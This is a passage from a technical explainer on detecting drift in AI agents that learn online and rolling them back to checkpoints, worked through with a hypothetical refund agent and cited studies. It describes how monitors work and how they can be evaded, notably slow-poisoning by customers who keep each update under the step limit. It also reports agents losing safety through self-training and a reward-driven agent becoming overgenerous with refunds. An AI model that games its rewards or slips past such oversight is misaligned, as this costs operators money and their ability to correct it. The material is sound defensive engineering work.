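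Drift on mathematics also did not predict how much a model forgot the languages. The lookup-table model had the least drift on mathematics but forgot its earlier languages as badly as the single-adapter model. General text rarely uses the table entries that a new language changes, whereas the earlier languages use many of them. Drift on each language's own inputs, measured from when the model had just learned that language, did track forgetting. The rank correlation was 0.85 across 18 pairs of language and method, and 0.71 in a second model.

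These results come from one training run per method, with the languages in one fixed order, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. They are still fairly convincing evidence that a probe set should contain the behaviour the operator wants to preserve. The refund agent's probe set should therefore include claims it should refuse as well as a sample of typical requests.

### Safety lost through the agent's own learning

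Shao and colleagues found that models can gradually become less safe during self-training, even when the data they generate for themselves contains nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

A weight-drift check would have detected changes in the weights throughout these runs, but the same updates also taught the models their tasks. Distance combines useful and harmful changes in one number, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

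A more refined measure would track only the weights responsible for safety, but it is unclear whether this would work. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that safety depends on a small set of directions among the weights, which would make this possible. But it also cites researchers who could not cleanly separate changes in safety from changes in ability.

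They measure safety drift without using the weights, as the drop in a model's average refusal rate across seven safety benchmarks after fine-tuning. They use several benchmarks because a single one can be misleading. They also count refusals of harmless requests that sound alarming, since a model that refused everything would otherwise look perfectly safe. The shop could do the same with two fixed sets of claims, one fraudulent and one legitimate.

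A behavioural test like this also covers changes outside the weights. Shao and colleagues used a program to search for a better sequence of steps for a coding agent. The best sequence it found was harmless-looking: generate three solutions independently, then combine them. With this sequence, the agent's refusal rate on risky coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the combining step favoured more detailed solutions, including more complete malicious code.

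Changes outside the weights can also be sudden. The same researchers tested their customer-service agent, which learned through stored memory, on ten requests after every ten rounds of simulated service. Its safety remained stable until round 60 and then collapsed, a change large enough to show up even in this very small test. Using the logs, they traced the collapse to an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 that had earned the agent a high rating.

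### When weight distance is useful

Weight distance is still worth measuring because it is easy to compute and needs no test data, judge or definition of good behaviour, so an operator can measure it after every update. It also covers every weight, including those that barely affect the model's outputs on the probe inputs.

Measuring weight drift is a good way to catch gross corruption, such as a damaged file, an adapter meant for another model or a learning rate with a misplaced decimal point. If a storage fault set a random tenth of the weights to zero, the relative distance would be about 32%. An operator who knows how far a normal update moves the weights would spot this before the agent handled any requests.

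The program must confirm that the distance is an ordinary number before comparing it with the limit. A failed update can fill the weights with invalid values, called NaN ("not a number"), which make the distance NaN too. In most programming languages, testing whether NaN is greater than the limit returns "false", so a simple check would pass a broken model.

A distance of exactly zero rules out weight changes as the cause of new behavior. If the refund agent starts behaving differently while its weights are identical to the reference copy, the operator can look for the cause in its notes, its tools or its customers.

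Weight distance can also register changes that a behavioural test misses. Suppose an attacker's messages teach the agent to approve any claim containing a certain phrase. If none of the probe inputs contains the phrase, the KL divergence measured on them may stay close to zero even though the weights have moved. But the weights may have moved no further than they would in an hour of normal learning, so the distance alone probably wouldn't expose the attack.

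## When to raise a drift alarm

A drift alarm is a rule for deciding when measured drift is large enough to justify a rollback. The operator has to choose which reference copy to measure from and how much evidence to require, and both choices affect how much the agent can learn.

### Fixed and moving references

The most cautious reference point is the copy that passed the shop's tests before release. The alarm goes off whenever the parameters are more than a distance R from that copy. The one-parameter refund agent started at θ = 0, so with R = 1 the alarm would go off at the 11th hourly update. No accepted version would grant more than 73% of requests.

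The same limit also blocks useful learning. An agent that must stay within R = 1 of its starting point can only grant between 27% and 73% of requests. If the shop sells a faulty batch of kettles and 80% of requests deserve a refund, the agent can't learn to grant that many. A larger R lets the agent change more, but Behdin and colleagues argued that the best policy keeps changing after release, so any fixed limit may eventually be too tight.

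The alternative is a reference that moves. Each time the system accepts an update, the new parameters become the reference for the next one. This limits only the size of each step. If no step is longer than s, the total drift after T updates is at most

‖θ_T − θ₀‖ ≤ T · s

Five hundred steps of 0.01 can add up to a drift of 5, and an agent that updates hourly takes 500 steps in three weeks. The total is usually much smaller. If the steps point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel out and typically total about 0.01 × √500 ≈ 0.22. But steps in the same direction don't cancel. The refund agent's parameter moved the same way every hour, and its largest step was 0.105, so a step limit of 0.11 would have accepted all 24 updates that took the agent's grant rate from 50% to 87%.

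Making fewer updates also reduces the possible drift. *RCCDA* (Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues, 2025) uses a threshold to decide when to update a model, with the aim of saving computing power. The system updates when recent losses suggest that the update is worth the computing power, and a running total of what past updates used makes the next one harder to justify. If the budget allowed the agent only one update every ten hours, the same 500 hours would contain 50 steps of 0.01, which could add up to at most 0.5.

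An operator can also combine the two references. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) does this for a small adapter around a frozen language model. The system runs each proposed version on a set of past tasks and measures how far its rewards fall below the best earlier reward on each task. It adds a margin that grows with the adapter's distance from a frozen reference. If the total is too high, the system moves the proposal part of the way back towards the current version and tries again, up to five times. The remaining allowance sets the maximum step size, so an agent that has forgotten a lot can only take small steps.

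The reference can also be the agent's best score so far. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) uses this rule for agents that rewrite their own instructions. An agent that starts badly and improves doesn't set off the alarm, but one lucky score can set the standard too high. Suppose the shop checks 50 refund decisions every hour, and the agent consistently gets 90% right on average. After a week, at least one of its 168 hourly scores will almost certainly be 98% or higher, so its normal performance will look like a drop of at least eight points.

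The operator also needs an estimate of how much a healthy agent varies. In simulations for *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for monitoring networks of agents, the measured drift of three healthy agents was 70% to 83% of the limit under one estimate. Under another, it was more than 20% above the limit, and all three agents received warnings. Measured drift was 3.3 to 8.3 times the limit for agents with deliberately added drift, so the choice of estimate probably matters most when drift is small.

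### Slow poisoning

An attacker can exploit a moving reference by keeping every change below the step limit. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues described such an attack in 2009 on detectors that learn what normal network traffic looks like and retrain regularly. The attacker adds a little unusual traffic, waits until the detector has retrained on it as normal traffic, and then adds more. Eventually the detector stops flagging traffic it would once have flagged.

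A group of customers could do the same to the refund agent. They could start with slightly doubtful claims, reward each refund with a thumbs-up, and make the claims a bit more doubtful each week. Every hourly update would look normal compared with the one before. Comparing the agent with a fixed reference would eventually reveal the total change, but only after the agent had paid many of the claims.

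Rules that check one action at a time can also miss gradual change. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) tested this with a scripted stand-in for a language model that chose between safe, borderline and risky tools. Over 200 steps, the researchers raised the share of borderline tools from 20% to 75% and the share of risky tools from 5% to 10%. The rules never triggered. A measure of overall deviation passed its threshold about 126 steps after the drift began, when the agent was choosing borderline tools about 55% of the time. The researchers controlled the drift directly, so the test doesn't show how the measure would perform against an attacker who knew about it.

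### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

A threshold on single measurements has to be set above the noise, so it tends to miss small, lasting changes. Change detection instead adds up evidence over time. The operator has to balance the false-alarm rate against the detection delay, the number of actions between the start of a fault and the alarm. A lower threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms.

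The classic method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a score S that starts at 0 and changes after each observation x:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln( q(xₜ) / p(xₜ) ))

Here p(x) is the probability of observation x in normal operation, and q(x) is its probability after the change. Observations that are more likely after the change raise the score S, and others lower it. The alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold h. S never falls below 0, so a long period of good behaviour can't push it low enough to hide a later fault.

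Suppose the shop wants to detect a rise in the refund agent's failure rate from 2% to 20%. Each failure adds ln(0.20/0.02) ≈ 2.30 to the score, and each success subtracts about 0.20, so about 11 successes cancel out one failure. By a standard result, an alarm threshold of h gives a mean time to a false alarm of at least eʰ actions. The three-in-a-row breaker's mean time is 127,500 actions, which the shop can match by setting h = ln 127,500 ≈ 11.8.

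Once the agent fails on 20% of its actions, the score rises by an average of 0.2 × 2.30 − 0.8 × 0.20 ≈ 0.30 per action. It reaches the threshold of 11.8 after about 40 actions and 8 failures, which takes just under an hour. The breaker takes 155 actions and 31 failures, or almost four hours. The bound on false alarms is conservative, so a threshold of about 9 would probably give the same false-alarm rate and reduce the delay to about 30 actions.

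| Agent's behaviour | CUSUM with h = 11.8 | Three failures in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on 2% of actions (normal) | false alarm after at least 127,500 actions on average | false alarm after about 127,500 actions on average |
| Fails on 20% of actions | about 40 actions on average | 155 actions on average |
| Two failures, one success, repeated | 8 actions | never |
| Every action fails | 6 actions | 3 actions |

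The simple counter is faster when the agent fails completely, and this would be a good reason to use both.

CUSUM requires both failure rates in advance, and it can perform badly if they are wrong. With these settings, the score rises on average only if the agent fails on more than about 8% of its actions. If the failure rate goes from 2% to 5%, the score keeps falling back to 0, and the alarm takes several thousand actions to go off. If the agent's normal failure rate is 10%, false alarms will be frequent.

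Missed failures cause the same problem. If the signal catches only 30% of them, the faulty agent's observed failure rate is 6%, which is too low for the score to rise steadily. The method is also designed for a sudden change, but online learning often causes a gradual one. An operator can run several CUSUMs with different values of q to cover more possibilities, but each one adds false alarms.

The same recursion works for other measurements, including KL divergence on a probe set, if the operator knows how they behave before and after the change. The operator has to choose a measurement before knowing what will go wrong, and *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) stresses how much depends on that choice. Detection is fast if the measurement matches the change that happens, but if the match is poor, there may be almost no chance of detecting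 it.

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Many drift alarms use a statistical test that compares recent results with the reference. The alarm goes off if the difference is so large that it would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. This threshold is reasonable for a single check, but an agent that updates hourly needs 24 checks a day. With a 1% chance of a false alarm at each check, the system makes a needless rollback about once every four days on average, and each one discards useful learning.

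*Who Drifted* (2026) studies how to tell changes in an AI system from changes in the model that judges it. In its experiments, a z-test repeated on recent data as it came in raised a false alarm in 75% of drift-free streams on one dataset and 67% on another. A calibrated version of Page–Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM, kept false alarms under control but missed a subtle change that made the judge more lenient.

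Borderline cases are especially difficult. *Evidence Before Expansion* (2026), which studies systems that decide whether to reuse a specialised model or add a new one, tested a drift exactly at the decision threshold. Repeatedly checking ordinary confidence intervals led to a decision in 64% of runs, although the decision was little better than chance. Methods designed for repeated checking postponed the decision in 90% to 97% of runs, but they took 1.8 to 2.6 times as long to decide clear cases.

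### Tests that stay valid under continuous checking

An e-process is a test that an operator can check after every action without increasing the chance of a false alarm. It works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that nothing is wrong. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, so the gambler can't expect to make money, and the probability of ever reaching $100 is at most 1% (Ville's inequality). Reaching $100 is therefore strong evidence against the claim, no matter how many times the operator has checked.

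For the refund agent, one such bet multiplies the money by 10 after a failure and by about 0.816 after a success. At the normal failure rate of 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 0.816 = 1, so the bet is fair. At a failure rate of 20%, it is about 2.65, and the money soon grows. The gambler can also change the bet as evidence comes in, as long as each bet is fixed before the next outcome. The gambler can therefore learn the new failure rate instead of specifying it in advance.

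CUSUM uses the same multipliers, q(x)/p(x), but resets the gambler's money to $1 whenever it falls below that. A plain e-process has no reset, so it is slow to detect a fault that begins late. After a normal day of 1,000 requests, the gambler would have almost nothing left and would need about 530 actions at the higher failure rate to reach $100. Resetting avoids this delay but weakens the guarantee, because CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm and the operator can only control how long that takes on average.

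*What Changed?* (2026) reports that an e-process raised no false alarms in its tests and took 20% longer to detect drift than a monitor without a valid guarantee. In *Who Drifted*, an e-process raised false alarms in 3% of streams and detected 83% to 100% of the drifts, depending on the dataset and type of drift. The extra delay seems worth accepting in exchange for far fewer needless rollbacks.

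The false-alarm guarantee in *What Changed?* covers only the period between one alarm and the next. After each alarm, the system chooses a new reference and restarts the test. If each period has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 50 periods can be about 40%. An operator who wants a lifetime guarantee has to divide the allowed error among the restarts. Changing the reference every hour is a worse problem, because a test that restarts each time collects evidence from only about 42 requests before discarding it.

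### Monitoring without correct answers

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) applies these methods to image classifiers that adjust their own parameters during use, learning from new images without labels (the correct answers). The reference is the original model's error rate rather than its weights, so the weights can change by any amount without raising an alarm as long as the model keeps performing well.

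The monitor uses a confidence sequence, a range for the average error that is valid at every moment at once with a chosen probability. If Lₜ is the lower end of this range at time t, U is an upper limit on the original error, and ε is the drop in performance the operator will accept, the alarm goes off when

Lₜ > U + ε

When labels are available, the guarantee requires only independent data and bounded errors. The researchers allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm over the whole stream, which is high for a system that triggers rollbacks.

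Labels are rarely available during use, so the system uses a proxy for actual errors, usually the model's uncertainty about its answer. It counts an answer as a likely error if the uncertainty is above a cutoff, and recalculates the cutoff after each update using 1,000 labelled examples from the original data. This method assumes that the share of correct answers the proxy wrongly flags rises above its original level by no more than the share of errors it misses. Checking this assumption requires labels from the new data, which the operator lacks.

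The assumption held in nearly all the experiments. On heavily distorted images, the monitor raised the alarm in fewer than 25 steps for all four adaptation methods. It correctly raised no alarm on unchanged images, or on satellite photographs where the error rose but remained acceptable. When the researchers set the learning rate high enough to make one model assign every image to the same class, the monitor detected this soon afterwards. But with methods that adapt only the last layer, the uncertainty proxy failed to detect severe shifts, and the researchers had to replace it with one based on each image's distance from typical examples.

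The assumption protects against false alarms but doesn't guarantee detection. If a model becomes confidently wrong, the proxy misses more errors, which makes the assumption easier to satisfy and the alarm less likely. Similarly, as the refund agent's grant rate rises and it becomes overgenerous, the probability it gives to its less likely choice falls from 50% to 13%, so by this measure it becomes more certain.

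Averaging over the whole stream also delays the alarm. Suppose staff label all of the refund agent's decisions, its failure rate is 2%, and the shop accepts an increase of five percentage points. If the rate jumps to 20% after one day, the running average passes 7% after about 385 more actions. If it jumps after 30 days, this takes more than 11,500 actions. Allowing for statistical uncertainty would lengthen both delays. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that their delays may be too long where late detection does much more harm than a false alarm. The shop would probably do better to have staff audit a random sample of recent refunds and restart the test regularly.

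### Tests that require evidence before an update

An operator can require evidence that an update does no harm before accepting it, rather than treating it as safe until a drift alarm is raised. One of Sengupta's gates runs the current and proposed versions on the same tasks and calculates a lower bound on the change in reward. It then subtracts a correction for how the update may change the agent's future data. The gate accepts the update only if the result is at least −ε, where ε is a small tolerance, so the agent keeps its current version when the evidence is unclear.

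This prevents a weak test from letting bad updates through, but it may also stop the agent from learning for a long time. The comparison also still uses a moving reference, so small losses can add up. With a tolerance of 0.01 on a reward between 0 and 1, 50 accepted updates could together lower the reward by up to 0.5.

To control errors across an unlimited number of tests, Sengupta gives test k an allowance of

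δₖ = δ₀ / (Z · k · log²(k + 1))

where δ₀ is the total error budget and Z scales the shares so that they fit within it. The allowance shrinks quickly, and the 100th test gets less than 1/4,000 of what the first one got. For a gate that requires proof of safety, this makes later updates harder to accept. For an alarm that requires proof of drift, it has the opposite effect, because the alarm needs stronger and stronger evidence to go off.

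The drift alarm in Sengupta's design uses an e-process to test whether the learned reward model has moved too far from a frozen anchor. If it has, the system keeps the last safe version. Once the error budget runs out, the reward model stops changing, so the alarm doesn't have to keep getting less sensitive. In the experiments, however, the anchor was a neutral starting point rather than a record of human preferences, so the model could stay close to it without matching what people wanted.

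Sengupta also says that the guarantees may not hold in a system whose own updates change its future data. The individual results come from published proofs, but it is still only a conjecture that they hold in combination. The gates may still work in practice even if the proofs no longer apply. The experiments provide little evidence either way. They measured success on 52 coding tasks in single runs, adjusted the choice among written strategies instead of training network weights, and left out the gate that compares proposed versions because it took too long.

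### A test on a laboratory cooling loop

*Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal–Hydraulic Surrogate Models* (Lim, Lee and Bang, 2026) tested a complete set of rules for a model that learns during use. The model forecasts temperatures, pressures and flows in a laboratory loop built like part of a nuclear power plant. It reads the last 60 seconds of measurements and predicts the next 10, so the correct answers arrive almost immediately.

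Only one model makes the live forecasts. The system trains possible replacements in the background and applies fixed rules to decide when to use them. A "window" here is one evaluation of the stream.

| Part of the system | Rule |
|---|---|
| Warning and critical levels | average error of at least 5 and 8 |
| Fine-tune | 4 warnings in a row and at least 16 samples |
| Retrain | 2 critical readings in a row, or 8 warnings with evidence of drift or an outdated model |
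| Cooldown | 4 windows after fine-tuning, 6 after retraining, 12 after failed fine-tuning |
| Limits on fine-tuning | blend the new weights 0.35 towards the old ones; reject if the output-shift ratio exceeds 0.35 |
| Check after an update | 16 recent and older samples; reject invalid predictions or more than 0.5% clipped to plausible limits |
| Trial of a replacement | 2 windows against the current model |
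| Promotion | average error falls by at least 0.02, with no worsening in large errors, warnings or clipping |
| Rollback | invalid predictions, or more than 2% of outputs clipped |

The cooldowns prevent the system from reacting again before the effect of its last change is visible. They are longest after a failed update, which seems sensible because an immediate retry would probably fail too. The promotion rule does not rely on average error alone, since a new model could lower the average while making the worst predictions worse.

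The tests covered two operating conditions that were absent from the original training data, with three random seeds for each. The frozen model had an average error of 7.06 and exceeded the warning level 56.8% of the time. Fixed rules alone reduced these figures to 6.54 and 46.4%. The best version, which added background retraining and a group of language-model agents that reviewed every step, reduced them to 5.72 and 35.8%. Its advantage over the frozen model was statistically clear, but the differences between the adaptive versions were not. The final models' average error on the original training data was 1.96, down from 2.91, so the updates didn't cause general forgetting.

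The full design also includes a rollback trigger for persistent critical error, but Lim and colleagues disabled it in the reported tests. Their results therefore support careful promotion of new models but provide no evidence about whether poor performance should trigger a rollback. A rollback could easily have made things worse here, because the error rose due to a change in operating conditions and the original model had the highest average error of all the versions tested. Error can rise because the agent has become worse or because its environment has changed, and an alarm based only on error doesn't distinguish between the two.

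### WhyLab's three safeguards

WhyLab, an audit system for self-improving agents that its developers released anonymously in 2026, uses a drift alarm as one of three safeguards. A detector looks for changes in a stream of evaluation results. A filter rejects apparent improvements that a fairly weak hidden influence could explain. A damping rule makes updates smaller when a measure of instability suggests that the agent's behaviour is starting to swing back and forth. (The filter uses a quantity called an "E-value", which comes from research on cause and effect and has nothing to do with an e-process.)

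Damping has an advantage over an alarm because it can respond to weak evidence with a small correction, whereas a rollback discards everything learned since the last checkpoint. But damping still depends on a measure that rises when the agent gets worse, and a steady, harmful drift like the refund agent's might not look unstable.

In the most informative test of the filter, a version that adjusted its own threshold did no better than one with a fixed threshold. The test, reported in *WhyLab Gemini 2.5 Flash Docker Validation (Honest Null Result)* (2026), covered 402 attempts at 67 coding problems. It didn't cover the drift detector or the damping rule, so it remains unclear how well they would work on real coding tasks.

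## Rolling back to a checkpoint

Programmers were restoring saved states long before agents learned online. Randell (1975), in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, described the recovery block, which protects a program against mistakes in its own design. A block holds several versions of the same routine and an acceptance test that every result must pass:

```
save the state
for each version, starting with the preferred one:
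    run the version
    if the result passes the acceptance test:
        discard the saved state and continue
    restore the saved state
report a failure
```

Ideally, different programmers write the versions, so a mistake in one is unlikely to appear in the others. The acceptance test is usually weaker than a full check. For a sorting routine, it might confirm only that the output is in order and has the right number of items, so a list that wrongly repeats one item would pass.

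Rolling back a learner is harder than rolling back a program in a recovery block. A recovery block tests each result before anything else uses it, so it always has a saved state from just before the mistake. A drift alarm may go off hours after a fault begins, when several saved copies of the learner already contain it. A recovery block also switches to a different program, whereas a rollback loads an earlier version of the same learner. That version has the same update rule and reward, so it may go wrong again in the same way.

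### What a checkpoint has to contain

The weights are only part of a learner's state. If the rest is missing from the checkpoint, the restored agent won't behave or learn as it did when the system saved it.

| Part of the state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Optimiser state | The first updates are too large or continue in the old direction |
| Replay data | The agent trains again on the records that caused the fault |
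| Memory and notes | The restored weights follow instructions written by the faulty version |
| Normalisation statistics | The same weights receive differently scaled inputs |
| Versions of tools, prompts and the base model | The agent calls tools that have changed, or an adapter modifies the wrong model |
| Random-number state | Nobody can replay the run exactly to find the cause |

The optimiser is the part of the training program that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. If these averages start at zero after a restore, Adam's first step moves every weight by the full learning rate, however small its gradient. Normally, a weight whose gradient is mostly noise moves by about a quarter of that, because positive and negative gradients cancel out in the average. If the program restores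 Adam's step count but not its averages, the first step is about three times the learning rate at the usual settings.

The opposite mistake is to restore the old weights but keep the current averages. Adam usually multiplies its average of the gradient by 0.9 at each step. If the faulty updates all pushed in one direction, the leftover average moves the restored weights the same way, by a total of about nine more steps (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9). This happens even if the new data contain no trace of the fault.

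Replay data cause a similar problem. If a rollback leaves the replay buffer unchanged, the next updates may use the records that caused the fault. Emptying the buffer avoids this, but the agent then can't learn until it has collected enough new records (32 in Fallah and colleagues' system).

Normalisation statistics are running averages that a learner uses to put its inputs on a standard scale. Suppose the refund agent scales each order's value by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. When the system saved the weights, these were $50 and $25, so a $100 order scored 2, which is unusually large. After a busy Christmas they are $100 and $50, and the same order scores 0. If the shop restores the weights but not the statistics, the agent will treat a $100 order as average, and a weight-drift check won't detect the problem because the distance between the restored weights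 and the checkpoint is zero.

Rolling back an agent's memory carries a risk, and so does leaving it alone. If the shop keeps the current notes and the faulty agent wrote one that customers like early refunds, the restored agent will read it. If the shop restores the old notes, the agent may lose its record of a refund it has already paid and pay it again. Such records are safer in the shop's own database, where a rollback can't change them.

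Checkpoints can be incomplete even in systems built for research. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose code is repeatedly rewritten by language models. One of the two search systems they used, OpenEvolve, doesn't save the state of its random-number generator in its checkpoints. When a run resumes, the generator restarts from the original seed, so the run doesn't proceed as it would have without the interruption.

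In a checkpoint of a model with 8 billion parameters, the weights take up 16 GB in a 16-bit format, and Adam's averages add 64 GB if the system stores them in 32 bits. For an adapter with 40 million weights, the figures are 80 MB and 320 MB, so an operator can keep many more checkpoints.

### Finding a copy from before the fault

Suppose the refund agent updates and saves a checkpoint every hour, on the hour. At 10:20, a group of customers starts sending fraudulent claims that distort its learning. The alarm goes off at 15:40. The checkpoints from 11:00 to 15:00 all include some of the bad learning, so the last clean one is from 10:00. If the shop keeps only the latest three checkpoints, from 13:00, 14:00 and 15:00, it has no clean one to roll back to.

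The number of copies to keep follows from the detection delay. Let D be the delay between the start of the fault and the alarm, and Δ the time between checkpoints. The system saves at most D/Δ copies in that time, rounded up, and the operator needs one more from before the fault:

N ≥ ⌈D/Δ⌉ + 1

Here D is 5 hours 20 minutes and Δ is one hour, so the shop should keep seven copies. Six would have been enough this time, but only because of the timing. If the fault had begun at 10:50 and the alarm had gone off at 16:10, all six copies would have contained the fault.

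The detection delay varies from one fault to the next, so the average is a poor guide to how many copies to keep. A three-in-a-row breaker takes an average of 155 actions to detect an agent that fails 20% of the time. Those actions take less than four hours, and the formula gives five copies for a four-hour delay. But some delays are much longer than average, and with five copies the shop would have no clean one left after about 30% of such faults. To cover 99% of them, it has to plan for a delay about 4.6 times the average.

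| Failure signal | Average delay | Delay that 1% of faults exceed | Hourly copies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every failure | 155 actions (under 4 hours) | about 714 actions (17 hours) | 19 |
| Catches 30% of failures | 4,924 actions (5 days) | about 22,700 actions (23 days) | 546 |

A weak failure signal therefore also increases the storage that rollback needs. The shop could save space by keeping hourly copies for a day and daily copies for a month, 54 in all. If it discovered a fault after three weeks, it would lose up to a day more of useful learning than with hourly copies. It should also keep the version that passed its tests before release, however old that version is.

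After an alarm, the shop has to work out which copies are clean, because the alarm shows only that something has already gone wrong. With a CUSUM alarm, the last time the score was at zero is a rough estimate of when the fault began. The shop can also test the copies. If every copy before the fault is good and every later one is bad, it can find the last good copy by testing the middle one and halving the range each time, which takes at most eight tests for 168 copies.

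A gradual fault has no such boundary. The one-parameter refund agent's grant rate rose in small hourly steps and exceeded 60% at the fourth update. If the shop's limit is 60%, the third copy passes the test, but its grant rate is already 58% and would exceed the limit again an hour later. It therefore makes sense to go back further than the last copy that passes, although this discards more useful learning.

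### When the fault comes back

Even a clean copy can become faulty again if the cause of the fault remains. If the shop restores the refund agent to θ = 0 but keeps the thumbs-up reward, the agent will become overgenerous again. With a drift limit of 1, the alarm would go off at every 11th update, and the agent would keep moving from 50% towards 73% and back. Rollback limits the damage but doesn't repair the agent, and each cycle also discards anything useful the agent has learned.

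The best-known example of deliberately changing what happens after a restore comes from ordinary training. *PaLM* (Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the training loss of its largest language model suddenly jumped on about 20 occasions. Each time, the researchers went back to a checkpoint from about 100 steps before the jump and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data, and the loss didn't jump again at that point.

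The jumps in loss seemed to depend on a particular combination of data and weights. When the researchers trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint, the loss stayed normal. Skipping the batches avoids that combination, even though there is nothing wrong with the batches themselves.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports no irrecoverable loss spikes and no rollbacks during training. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports no loss spikes over 15.5 trillion tokens and attributes this to a change in the optimiser. Restarting after a spike is therefore less routine than it was in 2022, although SOLAR, the 2026 pretraining controller, still restores a checkpoint after a spike.

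An online learner can skip data too, but this works only for some faults. If attackers sent the fraudulent claims between 10:20 and 15:40, the shop can exclude the records from that period. It must also keep similar claims out of later training data, or the attack will resume. If the reward is wrong, skipping old records doesn't help, because every new record has the same flaw. A jump is also easy to see on a training run's loss curve, whereas the refund agent's reward rises as the agent gets worse.

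Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that rolling back is more reliable than leaving the faulty version in place to correct itself through further learning, at least for agents that change their program code. They took 42 programs that had become unsafe and had language models repair them over six rounds. At the end, 14 of the 42 were still unsafe when the models had edited the faulty program, compared with one when they had edited the original correct program. The models received the same information about what had failed in both cases.

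The difference depended on which model made the repairs. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired all 42 programs whether it started from the faulty version or the original. Claude Sonnet 4.5 left one program unsafe when it edited the faulty version and none when it edited the original. It is unclear how far this applies to weights. Shao and colleagues tried to repair a model with extra safety training and largely failed, which suggests that learned faults can be hard to train away.

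The same study shows a fault returning in a different form. In one run, the selected program was correct at iteration 20, unsafe at 63, correct at 68 and unsafe again at 93. These were four different programs. The search for more efficient programs had produced a new unsafe one at iteration 93, so a blocklist of known bad checkpoints would not have prevented the second failure.

### When the old version no longer fits

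A checkpoint without the fault can still be unsafe to run today. Zhang and colleagues designed an experiment to study this problem. Each agent had to check permissions before taking protected actions. It started with a simple, correct program, which a language model rewrote so that the checks used fewer resources. A typical improvement was to store a user's permission and check again only when the user's access token changed.

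After four rounds, the researchers changed the rules. In one version, a user's permission could depend on another user's, and withdrawing the second user's permission cancelled the first user's without changing the token. A program that relied on the token would keep acting without permission. Of 24 programs optimised by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 became unsafe, although all had passed every test before the change. The original program checked the current permission every time, so it remained correct.

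For each of 72 runs, the researchers then looked at the most recent version that had passed all the old tests, which is the version an operator would normally restore. Under the new rules, 20 of these versions were unsafe, 15 had other errors, and 37 were fully correct.

One remedy is to run the current tests on an old version before restoring it, and to pause the agent if no version passes. In one experiment, 22 of 72 runs ended with an unsafe program when the system chose among saved versions using their old test results, but none did when it retested versions before running them. Retesting increased the number of tests by 23%. It still missed some problems, as up to two of the 72 final programs were unsafe on a separate set of more complicated cases, depending on how the system chose which program to edit next.

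Pausing matters because sometimes no saved version is good enough. In another experiment, a new rule required a receipt that no earlier program, including the original, produced. The language model wrote a correct program within one round in 23 of 24 runs and within two rounds in the other run. Pausing prevented an unsafe program from running during that extra round, as would have happened if the system had kept its current program running when nothing passed.

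The agents still improved under careful rollback. Over 12 rounds in a separate set of 288 runs, systems that restored only versions that passed current tests all ended with a correct program and reduced the cost of the agents' work by 43.5% on average. A less careful system reduced it by 60.9%, but only 193 of its 288 final programs were correct.

The savings exclude the cost of testing, which exceeded them when each version handled only one batch of work. At 100 batches per version, total costs were about 65% of the original. This is a problem for a fast learner like the refund agent, which replaces itself every hour, after about 42 requests. A thorough test of each version could easily cost more than the version is worth. Testing only at a rollback would be much cheaper.

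These results come from small tasks with explicit rules and tests that were correct by design. The agents changed their code, always starting from a correct program. An operator of a neural network is less certain about both the rules and the starting point. But the basic problem should be the same for weights, since a test result shows only how a version performed under the test's conditions.

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, showed how expensive a rollback of ordinary software can be. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician was installing new code on eight servers that sent customers' orders to stock exchanges, and missed one. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. On the eighth server, orders with this flag activated the old function, which kept sending more orders because it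 could no longer tell when a customer's order was complete.

On the morning of 1 August 2012, while looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started on those servers too. The SEC found that this made the problem worse. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost more than $460 million.

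The old code had been harmless for years because nothing used the flag. When the staff restored the code, they didn't restore the orders it had worked with. The shop could make the same mistake if a status code that used to mean "item returned undamaged" now means "awaiting inspection", because a checkpoint from before the change would approve refunds for items that nobody had inspected. Staff should therefore record changes to tools and data formats next to the list of checkpoints, and test an old checkpoint on current requests before putting it back into service.

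### What a restore leaves behind

In the fraudulent claims example, the refund agent handles about 220 requests between 10:20 and 15:40. If it grants half of them, it has approved about 110 refunds by the time the alarm goes off, and restoring the copy from 10:00 does not recover any of the money.

Engineers of distributed systems call this the output-commit problem. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a cash machine, which can't take back money it has dispensed. The survey's rule is that before a system sends any output to the outside world, it must make sure it can always recover the state that produced that output. The system may have to save more information first, which delays the output.

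To protect against crashes, a system only has to hold its output until it finishes saving its state, which takes very little time. Saving isn't enough for an agent that learns online, because the operator may later reject the state from which the agent acted. Its output would have to wait for the detection delay, the time by which any fault in that state would probably have come to light.

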